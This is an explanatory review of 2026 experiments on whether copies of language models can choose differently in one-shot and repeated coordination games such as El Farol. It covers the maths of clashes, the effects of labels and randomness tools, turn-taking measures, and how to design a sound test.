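Agents can crowd the bar because they misread the attendance record, overreact to last week's crowd or follow badly designed payoffs. Two experiments from 2026 remove most of these causes. In their simplest versions, two copies of a model each choose once, with no earlier rounds to learn from, and in some of the games they gain only by choosing differently. Copies of most models were bad at this, often because they reasoned their way to the same answer. Other experiments show that copies can choose differently when they have a source of outside randomness, or different labels and a rule for using them.

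### The arithmetic of a clash

Suppose a model asked for a city names Paris 70 percent of the time, Tokyo 20 percent and Rome 10 percent. Two independent copies both name Paris with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both name Tokyo with probability 0.04 and both name Rome with probability 0.01, so they agree 54 percent of the time. In general, if each copy picks option k with probability pₖ, the chance that they agree is

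p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

If two copies choose independently with the same probabilities, the chance that they make the same choice is the sum of the squares of those probabilities. The sum is 1 if both copies always pick the same option, and it is lowest, at 1/n, when all n options are equally likely. Two copies deciding whether to go to a bar therefore make the same choice at least half the time.

Two copies can do better only if something gives them different probabilities. If the first copy picks option k with probability pₖ and the second picks it with probability qₖ, the chance that they agree is the sum of pₖqₖ over all options. This is zero if the copies choose from separate sets of options.

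Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, extend the limit to larger groups. If N copies share the same probabilities over K options, the chance that they all choose differently is at most

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N−1)/K).

Two copies choosing among eight options without talking will choose differently at most 7/8 of the time, whatever the model, prompt or temperature. Similarly, if all ten players in the bar game go with the same probability, they can fill the bar exactly on at most about one night in four. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) adds that identical agents with no randomness cannot reach the best payoff in games of this kind.

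### Naming what nobody else will name

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name one item from each of 12 categories, such as a city, a colour, a letter or a month. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others were rewarded for giving the same answer as another participant, and the rest for giving a different answer. The models were told that the other player was also a language model.

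Each model answered each question 50 times in separate conversations. Ballestero and colleagues then calculated how often two of those 50 answers, picked at random, would agree. If 30 were Toyota and 20 were Ford, for example, the agreement rate would be (30 × 29 + 20 × 19)/(50 × 49), or 51 percent.

| Who is paired | Any valid answer will do | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
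| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Both people and models adjusted to the incentives. Copies were much better than people at choosing the same answer. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) also found that models often do this as well as people or better, although people did better when the obvious answer depended on culture. When participants were rewarded for choosing different answers, copies clashed nearly seven times as often as people did. Participants who picked evenly from 100 possible answers, or from all 26 letters and 12 months, would have clashed about 2 percent of the time, so people came close to the best possible result.

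Comparing people with copies is a little unfair, because two people have different memories and tastes, while two copies differ only in the randomness of their replies. Pairs of different models, which are more like pairs of people, still clashed 8 percent of the time, twice the human rate.

Results for copies also varied widely between models. Copies of Gemma 3 27B made the same choice 93 percent of the time when rewarded for differing and 92 percent when rewarded for matching, so the incentive made almost no difference. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 clashed only 11 percent of the time. The ten models that reason at length before answering had an average clash rate of 17 percent, compared with 44 percent for the other six. Reasoning may help, but the two groups also differ in other ways. The reasoning version of Phi-4 clashed 24 percent of the time, only slightly less than the ordinary version's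 28 percent.

### Five ways to push copies apart

Pairing different models cut clashes from 27 to 8 percent. Ballestero and colleagues also tried four changes that leave the model itself the same.

The researchers ran ten of the models at the highest and lowest temperatures each would accept. Copies agreed less often at the highest temperature under all three incentives, and more often at the lowest. Raising the temperature to help copies differ therefore also makes them worse at matching. Even at the highest temperature, the models clashed more often than people did.

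Next, they gave the models personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human participants. These personas contained nothing about the choice itself, unlike the personality prompts in Mori and Johnson's bar, which described how an agent felt about going. The personas brought the copies' results closer to the human results, though the copies still clashed more often than the humans did. When the two players were different models, personas did not help them choose differently more often and made them worse at matching each other's choices.

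A third change tested whether copies clashed because the models could produce too few answers. Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 models to list 100 valid answers, or every letter or month, and then pick one at random. Most lists were nearly complete. Two copies of a model clashed 12 percent of the time, down from 26 percent for the same 14 models in the original game, but choosing every answer with equal probability would have lowered the rate to about 2 percent. The models could list plenty of answers but still picked some more often than others when told to choose at random.

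When one copy picked from its list and the other answered the original question, they clashed only 4 percent of the time. The copies were following different procedures, so they no longer chose with the same probabilities.

The last change altered the description of the other player. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy reduced clashes by 2 percentage points, and telling it that it faced "another person" increased them by about 1 point.

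### The right logic and the same answer

Many models described the problem correctly but still chose the same answer as the other player. Ballestero and colleagues had another model classify the written reasoning. When the goal was to differ, the most common strategy was to look for an obscure answer, often while considering that the other player might do the same. The share of reasoning that used such strategies was 68 percentage points higher when the goal was to differ than when any answer would do, but the agreement rate was only 31 points lower.

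Their colour answers show what went wrong. With no incentive, the models said blue 78 percent of the time. When rewarded for differing, they mostly avoided blue, but about a quarter of their answers were teal and 14 percent were chartreuse. An obscure answer is a good way to avoid matching someone who thinks differently, but a copy that rejects blue for the same reasons is likely to choose teal too.

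Knowing that the other player is a copy can even make coordination worse. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can reveal the animal for a safe joint payoff of 5, or switch a light on or off for free as a signal. A correct guess from the signal earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10, but the players have never agreed what the light means. GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75 percent of the time. When told that its partner was an identical instance, it did so only about 5 percent of the time. Otherwise it behaved as if the copies shared a convention, but it turned the light on for either animal, so the signal carried no information.

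This was a matching problem, which copies are usually good at. The result suggests that copies can't rely on thinking alike to arrive at the same rule, even when they only need to agree.

### Whether a model can toss a coin

Copies with nothing to tell them apart need to randomise. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, distinguished the ability to choose the right probabilities from the ability to act on them. To test the second, he told six models the exact probability with which to choose each of two letters, with no opponent or prize.

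When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the letter with the higher probability, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 decisions. If ten copies at the bar treated an instruction to go with probability 2/3 in the same way, all ten would go. The letter-choice prompt named one letter with its probability and called the alternative "the other letter". Even when the probabilities were equal, GPT-6 Luna chose the named letter 84 percent of the time.

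The three models that could run with or without reasoning became more predictable when they reasoned. When a reasoning model is told to choose one letter with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, it tends to treat the more likely letter as the correct answer.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. They used it in almost every decision, and their choices matched the stated probabilities about as closely as true random draws would. A private random number barely helped the agents in Chong and colleagues' minority game, where they had no stated probability to apply it to.

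The tool was less reliable when the models had to decide for themselves whether to randomise. Foster tested this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player can be exploited. He also varied one player's prize for a particular match, which changes how tempting that choice looks but not how often that player should make it. Claude Haiku 5.5 used the tool in nearly every decision, but Gemma 4 used it in only 7 percent of decisions when the prize was raised. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies Foster read from a version of these games without the tool, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single choice. In one, it wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

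*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that stronger models moved towards random play when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium, while weaker ones stayed predictable. The most dependable arrangement for copies at the bar is therefore to state the probability of going and have software make the random draw for each copy.

### Two copies and a payoff table

Sinishaw and colleagues tested copies of 13 models on a wider range of games. In each game, the copies were told that their counterparts were running the same model, saw the payoffs and chose once. Some of the roughly 53,000 games rewarded matching choices, some rewarded different choices, and others mixed the two.

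They scored the copies' joint payoff, a, against three others: the payoff E of the worst symmetric equilibrium, the best possible payoff O and the worst possible payoff W. The score is

(a − E)/(O − E) if a is at least E, and (a − E)/(E − W) if it is lower.

It therefore runs from −1 for the worst outcome, through 0 for the equilibrium, to +1 for the best outcome.

Take a simple game with two options, in which each player earns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In the symmetric equilibrium both toss coins, for an average joint payoff of 1. The best joint payoff is 2 and the worst is 0. If both copies choose the first option with probability p, their score is

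4p(1−p) − 1.

This is never above 0 and equals 0 only at p = 1/2. A score of −0.5 means that each copy chooses the same option about 85 percent of the time, so their choices match in three out of four games.

Several open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, scored below −0.5 in the games that rewarded differing. They included Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, which had positive scores in games that rewarded matching. Each copy stated a probability for every option, and Sinishaw and colleagues calculated the payoff from those probabilities, so the models did not have to choose at random themselves. Stating equal probabilities would have scored 0 in the simple game.

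The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 both when players were rewarded for choosing differently and in chicken, where each player would like to hold firm but both lose badly if neither gives way. Two people deciding whether to visit a bar with one free seat face a similar choice. Most open-weight models scored close to zero in chicken.

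Results were worse in games between two teams of two or three agents each. One of these, the congestion game, resembles El Farol because everyone earns less as more agents use the same resource. When this game had two options, eight of the 11 open-weight models scored below the equilibrium, while DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5. With three options, those two also lost their advantage. Sinishaw and colleagues left both commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so those models' success with two players does not show how they would share a bar with five or nine copies.

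### Player 1 and Player 2

GPT-5.6 Luna's high scores are puzzling because, in the simple game, two copies with the same probabilities cannot score above zero. Separate random seeds don't change this, since both copies still have the same chance of picking any given option. If the real games had similar payoffs, the prompts must have differed between the copies in some way.

The most likely cue is the players' numbers. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the two copies "as Players 1 and 2", but they later attribute the weaker models' failures to the copies having no player index to break the tie. If each prompt included a number, a model could follow a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option and Player 2 takes the second". Calling both copies Player 1 would test this, because scores in the simple game would drop to zero or below if the numbers were the cue.

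Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of labels on two copies of a model that had to collect eight targets in ten steps. A target counted only if exactly one copy picked it. The copies followed detailed instructions to work out a division of labour and take the part that matched their label. At temperature zero, they succeeded in 0.7 percent of runs when their descriptions were identical, 92.7 percent when they were called A0 and A1, and 100 percent when they were called Leader and Follower. Without labels, raising the temperature to 1 increased the success rate to only 11.3 percent.

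Labels did not help without a rule for using them. In a similar test with an ordinary prompt, copies called Leader and Follower never succeeded at temperature zero. Both chose the same obvious target, collided, and then switched to the same second choice. This could explain why the weaker models in the payoff-table games clashed even when they knew their player numbers.

Similarity between copies becomes useful when they have labels, because they have to find the same rule, which is a matching problem, and then take different parts in it. At the ten-player bar, agents numbered 0 to 9 could take turns staying home without talking to each other. Agents 0 to 3 would stay home on the first night, 4 to 7 on the second, 8, 9, 0 and 1 on the third, and so on. Each agent would need to know the capacity, the size of the group, its own number and which night it was. They would also all have to choose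 this rule over the many others that work equally well.

Copies can also choose differently, without reasoning about roles, if they see different inputs. When Yuan and colleagues showed one copy the targets in reverse order, success at picking different targets with an ordinary prompt rose from 41 to 95 percent. The same reversal cut success from 97 percent to zero when both copies had to pick the same target, because each tended to take the first target on its own list.

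### What a shared history adds

When El Farol is repeated, copies may also come to differ because each has its own record of visits and payoffs. If chance leads two copies to choose differently once, one may become a regular while the other stays home. But the public part of the record can also lead copies to choose alike, as it did with the stronger agents in Chong and colleagues' minority game.

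*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) shows both effects. It places three, five or 11 agents in a ring, and each agent repeatedly chooses one of two colours, trying to differ from its neighbours. If all the agents start with the same colour and all switch to avoid a clash, they clash again in the other colour. GPT-4.1 Nano rarely escaped this loop. On a scale where 0 means no improvement on the starting position and 100 means the best arrangement in every round, it averaged less than 5. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, averaged between 57 and 73.

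The o3 agents noticed the loop in the record, and some wrote themselves a note to wait one turn before switching. Waiting breaks the symmetry only if some agents wait while others switch. In one run, three of the five agents kept their colours and the other two adjusted around them. A simple program in which each agent updated its colour with probability 0.3 came closer to the best arrangement than o3, averaging 75 or more. In a smaller trial, a GPT-5.1 agent proposed using the agents' ID numbers to decide who should switch, which would not depend on luck.

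In Riedl's 2025 paper *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Qwen3 agents often recognised in their reasoning that their group was oscillating but could not settle on a response.

Seeing a record of its own choices can also make an agent's choices more regular. When Foster showed six models their earlier choices and asked them to choose each letter with equal probability, five switched letters from one choice to the next 80 to 99 percent of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter. If ten copies alternated this way at a bar with room for five, each would go on half the nights. But if they all started with the same choice, the bar would be overcrowded one night and empty the next.

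Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, avoid the problem by using one model to represent a whole group of drivers. After each simulated day, the model judges which routes worked well, and a fixed formula raises the probability of using them. Software then draws each driver's route separately. Traffic settled close to equilibrium on three road networks, but kept swinging when language models updated the route choices directly.

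## What the experiments left unstated and what their scores show

Copies of a model often made different choices from one another once they had different labels and a rule for using them. A group that overcrowds the bar may therefore lack information rather than ability, and each team of experimenters left different information out of its prompts. The table compares four repeated games with the two main studies in which copies choose only once.

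| Experiment | Goal in the prompt | Capacity | Attendance the agents see | Communication | Description of the others | Measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Maximise your fun | Given | None in the scored version, though guests can tell from their payoff whether the bar was crowded | None | Other players | Average distance from capacity | A perfect score of 100 |
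| Takata and colleagues | None | Not given | None, though agents inside read whether the bar is comfortable | Messages to agents nearby | Other agents | Attendance, movement and messages | None, but a library for contrast |
| Mori and Johnson | Maximise total payoff | Given | The last 5 to 10 rounds | None | Other players, with no mention of language models | Overload rate, diversity, time without a place | Random play with probability C/N |
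| Chong and colleagues | Payoffs, but no instruction to maximise them | Follows from the rules | Only the winning side in the last three rounds | None | Other players | Payoff gap between stronger and weaker models | Coin tosses, and calculations for herding and sharing |
| Ballestero and colleagues | A reward for differing | Does not apply | None | None | Another language model | How often two answers agree | Pairs of people |
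| Sinishaw and colleagues | Payoffs | Does not apply | None | None | Copies of the same model | Joint payoff | Worst symmetric equilibrium |

None of these experimenters compared their agents with a group that takes turns going to the bar, which is the best the players can do. The agents in the four repeated games also had no information suggesting that the others might reason exactly as they did.

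### A rule, a capacity or a goal

If the ten players know that they want a high payoff, that the bar has six places, and how many people came each night, they lack only a rule for who goes. The game then tests symmetry breaking. The test is fair because identical players can pass it without names or conversation. Each can go with probability 0.6 until exactly six turn up, then repeat that night's choice from then on. Exactly six turn up on about one night in four, so the group takes about three failed nights on average to reach this point. Over 20 nights, the players would earn an average of 7.4 each, close to the maximum of 8, and overload the bar on about 8 percent of nights.

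This program leaves the same four people at home permanently. With room for five, the group could do better if everyone switched after the first even split, so that the two halves went on alternate nights.

Both programs require that players who stay home learn the attendance. In the version of the game that Huang and colleagues score, those players don't learn it, and even those who go can't tell a night with six people from a night with four. A low score in that version is therefore weaker evidence of poor symmetry breaking than it would be if players had full attendance figures.

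If the prompt also leaves out the capacity, the agents must learn it from good and bad nights. A good night with five guests and a bad one with eight would leave five, six and seven as possible capacities. The agents can narrow this range only if six or seven of them attend on another night, and no single agent controls attendance. A low score could then mean that the agents never worked out the capacity, or that they did but could not settle who should stay home. Comparing these runs with otherwise identical ones that state the capacity would distinguish between these explanations.

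If the agents have no stated goal, the experiment shows what a model tends to do when it reads a particular description. The agents' behavior can count as failure only if the experimenter supplies a standard. Takata and colleagues describe attendance near the threshold as a solution to "the unstated task of managing congestion", but the researchers set that task themselves.

Takata and colleagues found that, among the agents inside when the bar first became crowded, those that stayed for the next 50 steps had already been there significantly longer than those that left. They call this inertia and suggest that it may have prevented a rational exit. Whether leaving was rational depends on what the agents wanted. Staying was a mistake if they wanted comfort, but if they wanted company, the ones that had been there longest may have had the most reason to stay. Some agents may also have been more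 inclined to stay, both before and after the bar filled up.

The prompt in Chong and colleagues' minority game falls between these cases. It lists payoffs of +1 and −1 but does not tell the agents to maximize their score. Most readers would assume that was the goal, and the models probably did too, though this is a guess.

### For and against leaving the goal out

The main argument for such tests is that people who deploy agents may not think to mention crowding. For example, a thousand households might each ask an assistant to charge the car as cheaply as possible overnight, without mentioning the other households. If all the assistants chose the cheapest hour, they could overload the local grid. When a prompt explains the capacity and the consequences of exceeding it, the agent no longer has to notice the problem itself. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* makes a similar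 point that most models can play the best response to their opponents if a prompt tells them to, but that researchers then learn little about the models' strategic reasoning.

This is a good argument for not telling the agents about the crowding, but a weaker one for giving them no goal. The car-charging assistant has a task, and few people would deploy an agent without one. A more realistic test would give each agent an ordinary task and let it discover from the results that others are trying to use the same resource.

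The main objection is that the score may reflect the wording of the prompt, or the model's guess about what the experimenter wants. Wording can matter a great deal even when the prompt includes the rules and payoffs. Ilami and Heydari adjusted their El Farol game because its default settings led the agents to settle into staying home. After they set the capacity at 70 percent and presented the bar as the desirable default, attendance rose and fell in the textbook manner. Either change could be responsible, but someone who had kept the default settings would have reported that the same model rarely goes to the bar.

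The effect of wording also varies between models. Huang and colleagues gave models five versions of the same rules and also ran the original version five times. The repeats are needed to tell sensitivity to wording from ordinary variation between runs. LLaMA 3.1 70B scored between 58.3 and 64.2 across the wordings and between 55.8 and 64.2 across the repeats, so there is no sign that wording mattered. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 30.8 and 41.7 across the repeats, and its scores varied much more across the wordings.

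A prompt without a goal can still show what a model does by default. But testing a single wording shows only the default for that wording, and the result does not measure how well the model can coordinate.

### How a stated aim changes play

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* provides the most direct evidence on stated aims, from two other games played by agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. In the resource-allocation game, agents bid for a network's capacity and receive shares in proportion to their bids. In the Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and each extra unit makes every unit less profitable.

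Agents told to maximise their payoff "for THIS round only" played best responses to one another and converged to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over a stated number of rounds recognised that the game was repeated, but they changed their choices very slowly, and the outcome depended on their first moves. When the prompt omitted the number of rounds, their play became unstable.

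The agents cooperated clearly in the resource-allocation game when given a third prompt, which combined the multi-round aim with a "Key Insight for Collaboration". The insight was that if all the agents lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. The prompt also advised them to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. When two agents each value the whole resource at 2, the equilibrium bid is 0.5 and each earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9. In one run, an agent that had cut its bid to 0.1 wrote in its reasoning that the "Key Insight" was already working. The cooperation therefore came at least partly from the advice, and the longer horizon alone may not have been enough.

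The paper gives the fullest numbers for a Cournot game between two agents. Each agent chose an output and, for each unit it produced, earned 15 minus the two agents' total output. The payoffs in the table follow from this rule.

| Round | Output of agent 1 | Output of agent 2 | Payoff of agent 1 | Payoff of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
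| 3 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

Both agents began at the equilibrium output of 5. In round two, Agent 1 cut its output, which lowered its own payoff by one point and raised its opponent's by five. The opponent then cut its output too, and by round five both were producing 3.75, the amount that maximises their combined payoff. Cooperation weakened near the end. In round nine of ten, one agent raised its output to 4.5, and in the last round an agent produced 5.25, the most profitable reply to 4.5.

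The paper describes individual runs and does not report how often agents cooperated. When they did cooperate, they all did the same thing, which is easy for copies of the same model. At the bar, the best outcome requires agents to do different things, so an instruction to think about later rounds would not be enough to tell them who should stay at home.

One sentence in the prompt stating the agents' aim could still change attendance a great deal, even among equally capable agents. In the ten-player example, players who maximize only their own payoff overload the bar eight times as often in the symmetric equilibrium as players who all attend with the probability that is best for the group, about 0.39.

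The arrangement in which each player goes with probability 0.39 might break down in the last rounds, as the Cournot cooperation did, because each player could gain by going more often. Turn-taking should survive, because no player can gain on any single night by leaving the rotation.

Agents' behavior depends on what they observe as well as on their goals. In games with more than two players, the Gemini agents cooperated when they could observe one another's actions, but acted erratically when they saw only the total, even though the total was enough to work out their payoffs. Most El Farol agents receive only totals, so they may find it harder to cooperate than the two-player results suggest.

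### Equal totals without turn-taking

A group can have perfect average attendance because the same players always go, or because empty nights cancel out crowded ones. Counting each player's visits shows whether the same players always go, but not the order in which players went. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) propose six measures of turn-taking for a game in which several agents compete for one prize.

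One of these, exclusive alternation, also suits a bar with room for only one guest. With n players, a window is any run of n consecutive nights. Each window's score is the number of nights with exactly one guest, multiplied by the number of different players who went at least once, divided by n². The final score is the average over all windows, and it is 1 if everyone takes turns perfectly.

Suppose three players, A, B and C, share the bar for six nights. A goes on the first night, B on the second and C on the third. A and B collide on the fourth, C goes on the fifth and A on the sixth. There are four windows of three nights:

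- Nights 1 to 3 have three lone guests and three different players, so the score is 3 × 3/9 = 1.
- Nights 2 to 4 have two lone guests and three different players, so the score is 2 × 3/9 = 0.67.
- Nights 3 to 5 also score 0.67, because C goes alone twice and the other two both appear on the night of the collision.
- Nights 4 to 6 have two lone guests and three different players, for another 0.67.

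The average is 0.75. The next table compares this sequence with others. The fairness ratio, a common measure, is the fewest lone visits by any player divided by the most, counting only players with at least one lone visit.

| Guests on six successive nights | Overload rate | Fairness ratio | Exclusive alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, A, B, C | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| A, A, B, B, C, C | 0% | 1 | 0.67 |
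| A, A, A, A, A, A | 0% | 1 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C, A and B, C, A | 17% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Each goes with probability 1/3 (long-run average) | 26% | Close to 1 | 0.31 |

Average attendance, the overload rate and the fairness ratio are identical in the first three rows. The fairness ratio does not reflect that B and C never get in when A goes every night, because it leaves out players who never succeed. Only the alternation score separates the three rows. It barely distinguishes a bar that one player monopolises from one where everyone goes at random, but the overload rate clearly does. Papadopoulos and colleagues recommend reporting turn-taking measures alongside the usual ones for this reason.

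They tested their measures on simple programs that learn by trial and error. In one setting with three programs, the fairness ratio was 0.992, which looks nearly perfect, but exclusive alternation was only 0.203. Programs that moved at random scored 0.545 on exclusive alternation. Random players at the bar score lower because the bar has a lone guest on only 44 percent of nights, while 68 percent of rounds in this game end with a lone winner. Random play also had a fairness ratio of 0.967, so a high ratio was not evidence that the programs had learned to share.

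These were not language models, so the results do not show whether language-model agents take turns. Mori and Johnson note an earlier finding by Akata and colleagues that suggests they may do this poorly: GPT-4 failed to match a simple pattern of alternation in a two-player game. Mori and Johnson's measure, the longest run without a place, would reveal a player who never gets in, but not a group that overcrowds the bar on most nights and shares the few good ones evenly.

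The same idea can be adapted to a bar with six places for ten players. In the rotation described earlier, every player has exactly three good nights in any five-night window. One could therefore record the share of players with exactly three good nights in each window. The rotation would score 100 percent, and a fixed group of six regulars would score 0. Players who each went independently with probability 0.6 would average about 14 percent.

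### When a model knows the game

A model trained on text about El Farol might recognise the game and go 60 percent of the time because that is the well-known figure, or it might reproduce the swings in attendance that the literature describes. Either result would be weak evidence of how the model handles crowding in an unfamiliar setting.

Huang and colleagues worried that models might rely on memory of the problem, so they varied the bar's capacity. Their prompt describes a bar but never uses the name "El Farol". A model relying on memory should beat random play by the most at the famous capacity of 60 percent. The table gives the scores for two models and the calculated score for random play, in which each player goes independently with a probability equal to the capacity share.

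| Capacity | Random play | LLaMA 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 73.0 | 80.5 |
| 20% | 88 | 81.2 | 56.9 |
| 40% | 80 | 70.0 | 32.5 |
| 60% | 80 | 64.2 | 42.5 |
| 80% | 88 | 63.7 | 41.9 |
| 100% | 100 | 72.0 | 66.5 |

Neither model stands out at 60 percent, the threshold in the standard game. LLaMA comes closest to random play at 20 percent and Gemini at 0 percent. Remembering the standard game apparently gave them little advantage, though both date from 2024 and newer models may recognise more of it.

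Renaming the bar is the easiest way to disguise the game, but a model can still recognise it from its structure. Takata and colleagues go further by replacing the bar with a library, although this also changes what the model associates with going there. A setting such as booking time on a shared machine would hide the game better and be closer to the situations that worry engineers.

Unlike renaming, changing the payoffs can test whether agents weigh them or just repeat the famous 60 percent figure. If an evening at home becomes more valuable, the equilibrium probability of going falls even though the capacity stays at 60 percent, so agents that weigh the payoffs should go less often. The experimenter would also have to change the score, because a formula that rewards attendance near 60 percent would penalize agents that adjusted correctly.

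Researchers can also ask the same model, in a separate conversation, what the experiment is about. They could then compare how it plays with prompts it recognises and prompts it does not, to see whether recognition makes a difference.

### A minimal sound test

A sound test could use the ten-player bar for 50 nights, with the same payoffs as before. Every agent would learn the attendance after each night, and none could send messages. The number of nights would be in every prompt, since leaving it out made the Gemini agents unstable. The experimenter would then run five versions of the prompt:

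- **Goal, capacity and a rotation.** Each agent also receives a number and the rule for using it. Agents that fail here cannot follow the instructions, and their results in the other versions would mean little.
- **Goal and capacity.** The drop from the version with a rotation shows how much the agents lose when they have to break the symmetry themselves.
- **Goal only.** Any further drop shows the cost of having to learn the capacity.
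- **Capacity only.** The payoffs are missing too, so this version shows what the agents do when they know the limit but have no stated reason to respect it.
- **Neither goal nor capacity.** This shows the model's default behaviour, and the experimenter should report it as attendance instead of success or failure.

The versions with a goal need several baselines. Players average 5.1 each per night with capacity-matching random play, 5 in the symmetric mixed equilibrium, and 8 with turn-taking. The simple program that randomises until exactly six people go, and then repeats that night's choices, averages about 7.8 over 50 nights. It is the fairest comparison for agents without a rotation because it uses only what they know. A group that beats random play but scores well below this program has learned something but has not made good use of its own history.

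Each version also needs controls. The experimenter should repeat it with a second capacity, a second set of payoffs and several wordings, including one that does not mention a bar. In some runs, the experimenter should tell the agents that the others are copies of the same model. The results should include payoffs, overloads and their sizes, turn-taking and the correlation between agents' choices. They should also include a record of every choice so that readers can calculate other measures.

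The number of runs depends on how much they vary. The nights within a run are not independent, because agents react to what happened before, so each run counts as one observation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d between two versions, at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

16 × (s/d)²

runs of each, where s is the standard deviation between runs. GPT-4o's El Farol scores had a standard deviation of 22.1, so detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 80 runs per version. Huang and colleagues ran five. GPT-4o's average of 70.0 therefore has a 95 percent interval of about 43 to 97, which includes the 80 points that random play would earn. The 12 runs that Ilami and Heydari used for each setting can reliably detect only differences larger than about one standard deviation. Twenty runs per version would be a reasonable start, with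 more if the first results vary widely.

Twenty runs of all five versions would take 50,000 decisions. Chong and colleagues made 31,900 calls to their models for a pilot, and Ilami and Heydari made about 216,000 across their six games, so a small team could afford the runs, at least with inexpensive models.

There appear to be no published El Farol results for the strongest models of late 2026. The newest experiment, Ilami and Heydari's from November, used a 7-billion-parameter model. The closest evidence for a stronger recent model comes from Chong and colleagues' minority game with Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which the agents never learned how many players had chosen each side.
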